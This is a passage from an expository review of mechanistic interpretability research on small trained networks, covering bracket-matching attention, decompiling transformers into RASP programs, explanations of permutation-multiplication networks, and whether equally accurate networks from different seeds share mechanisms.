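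A new list is also more likely to have an answer that appeared in training for Sort than for Reverse, because the sorted answer doesn't depend on the order of the input. The 19,530 lists have only 461 different sorted answers. The list 4 0 2 1 3 3, for example, is one of 360 arrangements of the same symbols, and training will almost certainly have included some of the others. A held-out Sort score therefore mainly tests whether the network can handle a new arrangement of a familiar set of symbols. Lists of equal symbols are an exception because they have only one arrangement. If the list of six 3s is missing from the training set, no other training list has the same sorted answer.

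## Extracting programs from ordinary transformers trained under many settings (2026)

Transformer Programs are readable because Friedman and colleagues restricted the architecture before training. Researchers studying an ordinary transformer often begin with its attention patterns, but for bracket matching these patterns varied widely among networks with nearly equal accuracy. In 2026, another group instead rewrote whole networks as programs and repeated the extraction across network sizes and random seeds.

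### Different attention, similar accuracy

A standard way to check nested brackets is to keep a stack of open brackets and compare each closing bracket with the most recent one on the stack. An attention head could imitate this by putting its weight on the last unmatched opening bracket whenever it reaches a closing bracket. Earlier researchers had seen such patterns in trained networks. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether training usually produces them.

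The transformers had two layers with one attention head each and were trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. Every network predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most of the attention patterns did not resemble a stack. The patterns changed with the seed, the learning rate and the way the network encoded positions.

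To measure the variation, the researchers trained networks from 40 seeds and added up the squared differences between their attention weights on the string `[[[[]]]](((())))`. The average difference was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 between random patterns. Random patterns don't differ much by this measure because they spread their weight thinly, so an average close to 2.85 doesn't mean the networks are almost unrelated. Two networks that agree everywhere except at one position, where each puts all its weight on a different bracket, differ by 2.

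The appendix has stronger evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained on incomplete strings, the average differences rose to 11.92 and 14.51, because some heads attended mostly to the current position and others to the start. In three-layer networks, the first layer hardly varied between seeds, but the third layer differed by 24 to 26, compared with 3.33 for random patterns.

Restricting the architecture made the patterns much more reproducible. When the researchers replaced the first layer with a fixed code for each bracket's type and depth, the average difference on the original string fell from over 2 to 0.24.

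### Why many patterns work

A matched pair such as `()` has no effect on which bracket must close next. To be right at every length, a network has to make the pair's two brackets cancel out in the attention output. If every pair left a small remainder, the remainders from a long string of pairs would eventually outweigh the information about the bracket that is still open.

Let s(x, q) be the attention score that a closing bracket q assigns to an earlier bracket x, and let v be the vector that the head copies from each bracket. Leaving out normalisation, an opening bracket o and its partner c cancel when

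e^s(o,q) · v_o + e^s(c,q) · v_c = 0

The vectors don't depend on q, so this can hold for every q only if the difference s(o, q) − s(c, q) is always the same. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It allows very different attention patterns, as long as the scores of both brackets in a pair change by the same amount as q varies.

Even a head that weights all positions equally satisfies the condition, because the difference is then always zero. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can generate bracket strings of any length, and the networks they trained this way were more than 99% accurate. The general theorem assumes that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth.

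They also proved that two transformers can share a weight matrix and still compute different functions, so studying one matrix alone can mislead too. The proof uses pruned versions of large random networks, so it shows what is possible rather than what training tends to produce. Neither result rules out explaining a network as a whole.

### Rewriting the whole network

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) attempted such an explanation in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They translate a trained transformer into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP in which attention weights can take any value between 0 and 1. Like a Transformer Program, a D-RASP program starts with two variables, the token and its position number. Its *select* lines compute attention scores from pairs of variables, and other lines apply the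 MLPs and turn variables into scores for each possible output.

The translation works by multiplying out sums. In the first layer, the residual stream is the sum of a token part and a position part, so an attention score has the form

(t + p)(t′ + p′) = tt′ + tp′ + pt′ + pp′

and each head becomes four *select* lines. Layer normalisation gets in the way, because it divides every vector by its own standard deviation, which changes with the input. Huang and colleagues replace that divisor with a learned constant. They proved that the translation is exact for any network whose normalisation is linear in this way. For real networks they have to test whether the replacement changes the answers.

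The full program is usually far too long to read. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the start to 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a *select* line for every pair of variables. A one-layer network becomes 56 lines of code, and a four-layer network becomes 16,201,616.

The researchers next remove unnecessary parts of the network. They train a mask for every connection and replace masked connections with constants. The training objective penalises both the number of connections left and any change in the network's output. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they first prune whole components, then individual paths through the network, and finally pairs of variables in the attention scores.

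They then try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple named operations, such as "find the same symbol". This worked for 34% of the *select* operations and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same answer as the network at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. They choose the shortest program that passes. The last round of replacements can push a program back below the threshold. For one network that computes three majority votes at once, agreement fell from 92% to 80%. The published sorting program gets 90% of lists right, although its network sorts nearly all of them.

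### Three lines from 56 or 16 million

The clearest result comes from a task in which the network reads a string of letters and names the most frequent one. This is easier than Most-Freq, which requires a full ranking. Huang and colleagues decompiled a one-layer and a four-layer network, both with four heads per layer, and got equivalent programs. In simplified form:

```
shares = aggregate(all positions equally, token)
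scores = project(shares, each letter to itself)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

The string a b a c a has seven symbols, counting the start marker and the separator. The average gives a share of 3/7 to a and 1/7 each to b and c, so a scores highest. The short programs agree with their networks on at least 99% of inputs.

The researchers also trained the one-layer configuration with ten new seeds. All ten networks yielded the same program, although the pruned networks had seven different wiring diagrams. A program doesn't record which head does the counting, so it can be the same for networks that use different heads to count.

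Pruning searches for a part of the network that is enough to reproduce its answers. The four-layer network may contain redundant ways of counting that pruning removed, so the result is good evidence that both networks contain this mechanism but weaker evidence that they contain no others.

### The sweep and its selected networks

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For each task they tried 108 configurations, combining 1, 2 or 4 layers, 1, 2 or 4 heads per layer, widths of 16, 64 or 256, two learning rates, and training with or without dropout. They trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested length generalisation on inputs of 51 to 150. For each task they kept the network that did best on the longer inputs, and sometimes a few others for comparison.

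Eight of the algorithmic tasks length-generalised in at least one configuration, and the researchers could decompile a network for each. They could not decompile networks for the other three, which were copying arbitrary strings, binary addition and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. Fourteen of the formal languages length-generalised, and the researchers could decompile networks for nine of them.

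These counts describe the best of many runs. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the 108 configurations length-generalised, so we can't tell from the sweep how common readable networks are. They also chose the networks by their scores on the longer inputs, so those scores are somewhat higher than a new run would get.

### Ten new seeds

The seed experiment gives a better idea of typical runs. For each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained one configuration with ten seeds. A network counted as length-generalising if it got more than 90% of inputs entirely right at lengths 101 to 150. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs of decompiled networks for the same task that have different programs, calculated from their counts of distinct programs. It gives a range where the counts don't determine the exact share.

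| Task | Length-generalised | Decompiled | Distinct programs | Pairs with different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0% |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0% |
| Sort | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 | 20–56% |
| Copy, no repeated symbol | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 3 | 52–76% |
| Reverse, no repeated symbol | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 | 58–83% |
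| Copy, no repeated pair | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 4 | 71–86% |
| Count from one number to another | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 | – |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 | 100% |

Of the 80 networks, 56 length-generalised and 56 could be decompiled, though these were not all the same networks. The two weakest tasks, counting and interleaved majorities, show the effect of selection. In the original sweep, the same configurations had seemed to succeed, scoring 94.8% and 91.7% at the longest lengths. Other configurations had scored higher, at 99.3% and 97.9%, but the researchers did not repeat those with new seeds.

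Sorting is the most convincing case of a reproducible mechanism that does more than count. The network reads a list of distinct numbers and writes them out in increasing order. At each step, its one attention head favours the smallest number larger than the one just written, and the MLP turns that preference into a definite choice. Given the list 10 15 4 9, for example, the network writes 9 after it has written 4. All ten seeds had the same pruned wiring diagram, and the matrices in their programs had an average correlation of 0.96.

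For the two copying tasks and reversal, most pairs of decompiled networks had different programs. Huang and colleagues say the programs from different seeds are often similar, and even a small change makes two programs count as distinct. But for reversal, the average correlation was only 0.67 even between networks with the same wiring diagram.

Some of the differences may come from the pruning. The researchers pruned each of 21 networks repeatedly with different penalties for length and considered every run that passed the 90% threshold. Ten networks gave the same program in all of these runs. For the other eleven, changing only the penalty could change the program, although the wiring diagrams were usually smaller or larger versions of one another.

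### Size, learning rate and training time

Networks of very different sizes could perform about equally well. On reversal, a network with two layers, one head per layer and width 64 got 99.2% of the longest inputs right, and one with four layers, one head per layer and width 256 got 99.6%. A network with two layers, four heads per layer and width 256 got none right. All three scored 100% at the training lengths, but only the first two could be decompiled.

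On counting, the network with one layer, four heads and width 256 scored 94.8% on the longest inputs at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 0% at 0.001. This is weak evidence that the learning rate caused the difference. Only one of the ten new seeds succeeded at the lower rate, so a failure was likely at either rate. The comparison between architectures has the same weakness, because most of its networks were trained only once.

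In one network, further training changed the mechanism without much effect on accuracy. The task was to copy a list in which a symbol can appear more than once but no pair of adjacent symbols can, so the network has to match the last two symbols it wrote to find its place. After 3,300 updates, the extracted program matched each of the two symbols separately and added the scores. By the end of training, an MLP combined the three latest symbols into one variable, and a single attention step compared these combinations. Accuracy on the longest inputs was 99.8% after 3,300 updates and 99.7% at the end.

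### Length generalisation and readable programs

Zhou and colleagues had linked success on longer inputs to tasks that a short RASP program can solve, and Huang and colleagues tested whether the trained networks contain such programs. In their main comparison on algorithmic tasks, they could decompile all 13 networks that length-generalised and none of the other 18, although ten of those 18 were partly trained versions from just two training runs.

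The match between length generalisation and decompilability was less exact with new seeds. On copying without repeated pairs, three networks length-generalised but could not be decompiled, while on interleaved majorities, two could be decompiled but did not length-generalise. Some of these networks may have fallen just short of the 90% cut-off that both labels depend on.

The test itself may also create part of the link, because a program must match the network on inputs of up to 150 symbols, including those the network gets wrong. If a network's wrong answers are erratic, no short program is likely to reproduce them, even if the network uses a simple method on short inputs. The researchers therefore required a match only up to length 50 for six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on the longest inputs. Three then passed the first pruning stage, while the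 other three stayed near 0% agreement once normalisation was linear. So some networks that fail on long inputs may still have a readable method for short ones.

Extraction succeeded on nine of the 14 formal languages, but three of the nine are very easy, so the successes are weaker evidence than they first appear. For strings made only of 1s, the extracted program is a constant. For two other languages, the program only needs to look up which symbols may follow the current one, so it doesn't use attention.

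In all five failures, the network depended on ordinary layer normalisation. One failure was on a bracket language with at most three levels of nesting, although the method worked for limits of 2, 4 and 12. The cause seems more likely to be that particular network than the language, but the researchers did not report results from new seeds for the formal languages.

Another of the five is the set of strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Theory predicts that RASP-like programs of the relevant kind cannot express this language, yet the network scored 100% at every length tested. Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings were too easy. If so, the failed decompilation was a better sign than the accuracy score that the network had not fully learned the language.

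The bracket programs also help explain how networks with different attention can solve the same task. These languages have only one type of bracket, so counting is enough. For the limit of four levels, attention is uniform, as in Wen and colleagues' proof, and gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. An MLP then allows another opening bracket if

share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of start marker

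Every input has exactly one start marker, so its share sets the scale and the rule works at any length. The networks for limits of 2 and 12 weight opening and closing brackets unequally, and their MLPs and output weights compensate for the imbalance. Their attention patterns look different, but their programs are more complicated versions of the same counting method.

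## Same accuracy, different mechanism: what agreement between runs can show

A small network that learns to combine permutations is the best test case so far for whether equally accurate networks work the same way. Between 2023 and 2024, three research groups studied nearly identical networks for this task, almost all of which had perfect accuracy, and each group explained them differently.

### Multiplying permutations

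A permutation is a rearrangement. Three balls in places 1, 2 and 3 have six permutations, including the one that moves nothing. Doing one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. For example, if b swaps the balls in places 1 and 2, and a then swaps those in places 2 and 3, the ball from place 1 ends up in place 3, the ball from place 2 in place 1, and the ball from place 3 in place 2.

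Mathematicians call a set with this kind of reversible combination rule a group. The numbers from 0 to 112 under addition modulo 113 form another group, C₁₁₃. Most of the experiments use S₅, the 120 permutations of five objects, which gives 14,400 pairs to multiply.

The network receives a and b and must output their product. It has one hidden layer, usually with 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, applies ReLU, and uses the result to raise or lower the score of every candidate answer. The examples below use three balls to keep the arithmetic short, although the resulting 36 pairs would be too few for these training experiments.

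### An explanation with matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) based their explanation on representation theory. A representation gives every group element a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product. For example, the six permutations of three balls correspond to the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle. Swaps are reflections, and the two permutations that move every ball are rotations by 120° and 240°, so each permutation a has a 2 × 2 matrix ρ(a).

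According to this explanation, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

score(c) = tr( ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c)⁻¹ )

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the correct answer the matrices cancel to the identity, which has trace 2. A reflection has trace 0 and either rotation has trace −1, so every wrong answer scores lower. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), which makes the Clock algorithm a special case.

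A group has several basic representations, and a network can use any selection of them. The main S₅ network used the sign representation, which records whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional standard representation, which extends the triangle to five objects. Together their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. When Chughtai and colleagues deleted the standard representation of the product from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

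In "A Toy Model of Universality", Chughtai et al. (2023) trained two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each, and another 50 networks on S₅. They found the same algorithm, which uses matrix representations of the group, in all the networks they analysed, but the choice and number of representations varied between seeds. They called this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a family of solutions, and against strong universality, in which they share the same features.

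The evidence was weakest for the multiplication. Among the neurons that used the standard representation, only 11.3% of the variance came from the matrix of the product, while 76.7% came from the separate matrices of a and b. The deletion experiments showed that the product component mattered, but not how ReLU neurons could compute it.

### An explanation with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment for S₅ and S₆. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, they noticed that the input a neuron receives from *a* takes only a few distinct values.

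A neuron might check whether the ball that starts in place 1 ends up in place 3 after permutation b and then permutation a. The ball gets there only if b moves it to the place whose ball a then moves to place 3.

The neuron can test whether the product moves the ball from place 1 to place 3 by giving places 1, 2 and 3 the numbers 2, 0 and −2. It takes the number of the place from which a moves a ball to place 3, and subtracts the number of the place to which b moves the ball from place 1. The result is zero exactly when the two places match. ReLU sets negative results to zero, so a second neuron computes the same difference with the opposite sign. If either neuron is active, the product does not move the ball from place 1 to place 3, and the output weights lower the score of every candidate that does.

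Three balls have nine such pairs of start and end places, and five balls have 25. The correct answer never loses points, and every wrong answer misplaces at least two balls.

The permutations that move the ball from one particular place to place 3 form a coset, which is the set you get by multiplying every element of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the full one) by one fixed element. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ for the one whose cosets best matched each neuron's values. Across 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆, more than 99% of neurons concentrated on cosets to some extent, most of them almost perfectly. Removing the neurons that did not left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, and the other two still scored 98% and 99%.

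Cosets also explain why the scores had looked like traces. A candidate answer puts three, one or no balls where the correct answer puts them. If it loses one point for each misplaced ball, it scores 0, −2 or −3. The corresponding traces are 2, 0 and −1, each 2 higher than the score. The two mechanisms can therefore produce the same scores up to a constant, so a close match between scores and traces doesn't show which mechanism produced the scores.

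### The corners of a triangle

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that connects the two explanations. The matrices in these networks permute a small set of points. For three balls, the points are the corners of the triangle. For S₄, they can be the corners of a tetrahedron, which the researchers recovered from a trained network's weights.

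Each neuron projects the triangle's corners onto a line. If the line is parallel to one side, the three projected points are equally spaced, like the values 2, 0 and −2 in the coset neuron above.

Each earlier explanation allows neurons that the other rules out. A neuron built from arbitrary combinations of matrix entries could take six different values for the six permutations, but the coset explanation allows only three. The coset explanation would work equally well with the values 3, 1 and −1, since only differences matter, but a neuron built from the triangle's matrices must have values that add up to zero. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they are projected corners of this kind.

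They also described how the neurons work together. In simplified notation, the neurons for one representation contribute

score(c) = − Σ ( u · ρ(c)v ) · ReLU( u · ρ(a)d − d · ρ(b)v )

where the sum runs over all pairs of corners u and v, and d is the direction of the line. Inside the ReLU, the first term is the position on the line of the corner that a moves to u, and the second is the position of the corner to which b moves v. They cancel when the product moves v to u, just as in the coset neuron.

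If every neuron uses the same line and no pair of corners is missing, the correct answer wins by the same margin on every input. With three balls and corners projected to 1, 0 and −1, the correct answer always scores 2, while two wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1.

The number of corners helps predict which representations networks will learn. The standard representation of S₅ needs five corners and therefore 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair, including each corner paired with itself. Another four-dimensional representation needs ten corners and 100 neurons, and networks learned it less often in the 50 runs by Chughtai and colleagues. The six-dimensional one needs 400 neurons and never appeared. The prediction is imperfect, because some networks learned one five-dimensional representation that needs 144 neurons, presumably with some pairs missing.

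### Which evidence decided

Stander and colleagues had tested their explanation by changing the networks. Swapping the weights for a and b reduced accuracy from almost 100% to 1%. Reversing the sign of one set of weights reduced it to zero, but reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss. All of this fits the coset explanation, and they thought the matrix explanation did not predict the last result.

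Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are zero alone and the whole group, so a network can't use the coset method. The results still followed the same pattern. Swapping the weights reduced accuracy to 3.85%, reversing one sign reduced it to zero, reversing both signs left it at 99.69%, and using the absolute value lowered the loss. Passing the tests is therefore only weak evidence for the coset explanation, although failing them could have refuted it.

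A more demanding test was whether an explanation could guarantee a network's accuracy with less work than trying every input. Wu and colleagues built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculated the correct answer's lead over the other answers. They then calculated how much this lead could shrink, at most, in the real network. If the lead is 5 points and can shrink by at most 3, the real network's answer must be right. If it could shrink by 8, the explanation does not guarantee a correct answer for that input.

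They applied this to 100 networks trained on S₅, which averaged 100% accuracy when tested on every input. Proofs based on the explanation with corners guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks, the proofs guaranteed nothing. Proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed no accuracy above 0% for any of the networks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is only weak evidence against the coset explanation, because the way they turned it into a proof may have given too low a guarantee.

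The failures are at least as informative for replication. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the explanation, either because different neurons used different lines or because pairs of corners were missing. All 100 runs had the same hyperparameters and training examples, so which networks fitted the explanation depended on chance in training. Accuracy did not distinguish the networks that fitted from those that didn't, although networks with inconsistent lines tended to have a higher loss and larger weights. The share that departed was similar for S₄ (48%) but much higher (78%) for A₅, the even permutations of five objects, with somewhat different training settings. How these networks reach high accuracy is still partly unexplained.

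### A rerun on a group without cosets

In *Replicating Toy Models of Universality*, mapreader4 (March 2024) retrained four networks on C₁₁₃. The scores and the input and output weights matched the matrix explanation, and each network used different representations, with little repetition. mapreader4 counted three of the original paper's five results as confirmed and said the other two needed a group with more complex structure.

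This rerun could not have revealed the dispute about cosets because 113, like 53, is prime, so C₁₁₃ has no nontrivial proper subgroups. The rerun also did not examine the hidden layer, where the matrix multiplication supposedly takes place. Matching scores can't show that it does, since a Pizza network can also produce scores close to cos(w(a+b−c)).

Even the variation between seeds is weak evidence about universality here. Multiplying every number by a fixed constant modulo 113 can turn any of the 56 frequencies into any other without changing the addition problem. Training from random weights therefore should not favor any of them, and four networks that use a handful each should rarely learn the same set. The representations of S₅ differ in size and in the resources a network needs to implement them, so it is more surprising that networks learn different ones.

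### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests would single out one explanation even for a network small enough to search exhaustively. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics, where it means the data allow only one answer.

In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers listed the network's possible circuits, meaning parts of it that connect the inputs to the output, and ran each one with everything else removed. 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly.

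Next, they tried to label every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activity above 0.5 counts as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 1.5. The researchers accepted every labelling that was consistent from layer to layer and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

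They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates and looking for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing those neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, and they could be located in the network in 159 ways.

When the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of circuits, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

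The totals make some of this variety look more troubling than it is. A circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit, and many labellings may differ only in the choice of cut-off. XOR has only four input patterns, so matching its outputs rules out few candidates. Sorting lists of one to six numbers, each with five possible values, has 19,530 inputs and would rule out many more, though it needs a larger network.

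Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. One is to accept many explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. Another is to prefer the simplest, but this still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a rival. They find stricter tests more promising, such as requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it leaves out. They accept that the problem might fade in large models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

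All 45,543 explanations describe the same weights, whereas two training runs can produce networks that work differently. These two cases are easy to confuse when papers disagree. The dispute between Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues was mostly about explanations, because every network that Wu and colleagues examined had both the matrix property and the coset property. Networks do differ, however, in whether all their neurons share one line. Researchers can tell which kind of disagreement they have by applying both methods of analysis to the same weights before retraining.

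### Settings of the interpreting method

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits found in one network depend on the method's settings and on the choice of examples. The methods they tested estimate how much the output would change if the signal along one connection came from an altered input. The methods then average these estimates over a set of examples and keep the most important connections.

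The researchers studied three language models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on three simple language tasks. They resampled the same examples 100 times, with replacement, and reran circuit discovery on each sample. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections that both contain by the number that at least one contains. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. With newly generated examples, the average was 0.79.

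Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On a task in which the instruction-tuned Llama model must name a later year than the one in the prompt, two settings produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections and an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. On another task, circuits from some settings had an overlap as low as 0.071. This is less worrying because those circuits disagreed with the model on about 70% of inputs or more, so they were poor explanations anyway.

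These percentages may not carry over to small algorithmic networks. Researchers can often run such a network on every possible input, which removes the variation from sampling examples. The result can still depend on the method's other settings, such as the cut-offs, the way of averaging, the choice of altered input or the pruning penalty that changed some of Huang and colleagues' programs. A study that compares mechanisms across seeds therefore needs to measure how much the result changes when the same method is applied to one network under several reasonable settings. If two seeds differ by no more than this, the difference is not evidence that training produced different mechanisms.

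### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond to the identifiability problem by comparing families of networks. They test whether two networks share an algorithm without first describing that algorithm.

For each network, they make variants by changing parts that don't seem to matter for the task. They then ask whether the first network's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variant or to that of the second network. They do the same in the other direction and repeat the comparison many times. If the networks share an algorithm, each network's own variant should be closer only about half the time. If the algorithms differ, it should nearly always be closer. The researchers turn this into a score called congruity:

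congruity = 1 − | s/n − 1 |

where n is the number of rounds, each with one comparison in either direction, and s counts how often the network's own variant was closer. If that happens half the time, s/n is 1 and congruity is 1. If it happens every time, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

To check the score on known algorithms, Sun and Toneva chose the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand in RASP and turned them into transformers. Four solutions sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva then generated 100 variants of each solution, with different architectures and weights but the same intended algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not distinguish them.

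Congruity was high between variants of the same solution. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting solutions and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. These averages mean that a network's own variant was closer in about 79% of comparisons within the sorting group and 99.5% across groups. The score can therefore reflect broad similarity between solutions as well as an exact match. The 0.43 may overstate how similar the sorting solutions are, because it seems to include each solution compared with itself. If those four comparisons scored close to 1, the average between different sorting solutions would be about 0.24.

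The test assumes, among other things, that the variants keep the original algorithm. The construction of hand-built networks is meant to ensure this, but for a trained network someone first has to find out which parts don't matter. Sun and Toneva used published circuits for this when they compared language models, so any instability in circuit discovery can affect the score.

They also measure similarity by how well a linear formula converts one network's activity into the other's, so they could miss the similarity between two networks that hold the same information in nonlinearly related forms. Their mathematical guarantees hold only if the networks give similar outputs on the task and differences between implementations show up in the internal activity. Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm, as it did for the Clock and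 the Pizza.

In the language-model test, congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier analyses in which the families used different circuits for the same task. A natural next step for small tasks would be to train one configuration with many seeds, group the networks by congruity, and read the code of one network from each group.

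### What extracted code settles

Transformer Programs avoid part of the identifiability problem because nobody has to choose a cut-off that turns a neuron into AND or OR. The extracted code specifies the computation the network performs. But several explanations become possible again when someone condenses hundreds of lines of code into a short description, because different parts of the code may each be enough to produce the right answers.

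Exact code from one run is weak evidence of how often training produces the same computation. If a mechanism is found in the only network examined, the 95% lower bound on the share of runs that learn it is just 5%. If all of ten networks have it, as with the program that Huang and colleagues extracted for naming the most frequent letter, the bound rises to 74%. Wu and colleagues found no departure from their explanation in 55 of 100 networks, which suggests a rate between about 45% and 65% for those training settings.

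Matching accuracy can't show how many runs share a mechanism. The one-layer sorting network from 2024 was as accurate as the best programs from 2023, but it must have sorted differently from the program that Friedman and colleagues explained. Comparing the programs' code would exaggerate the differences, since swapping two attention heads changes the code without changing the computation. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences in the code matter before they count shared mechanisms.
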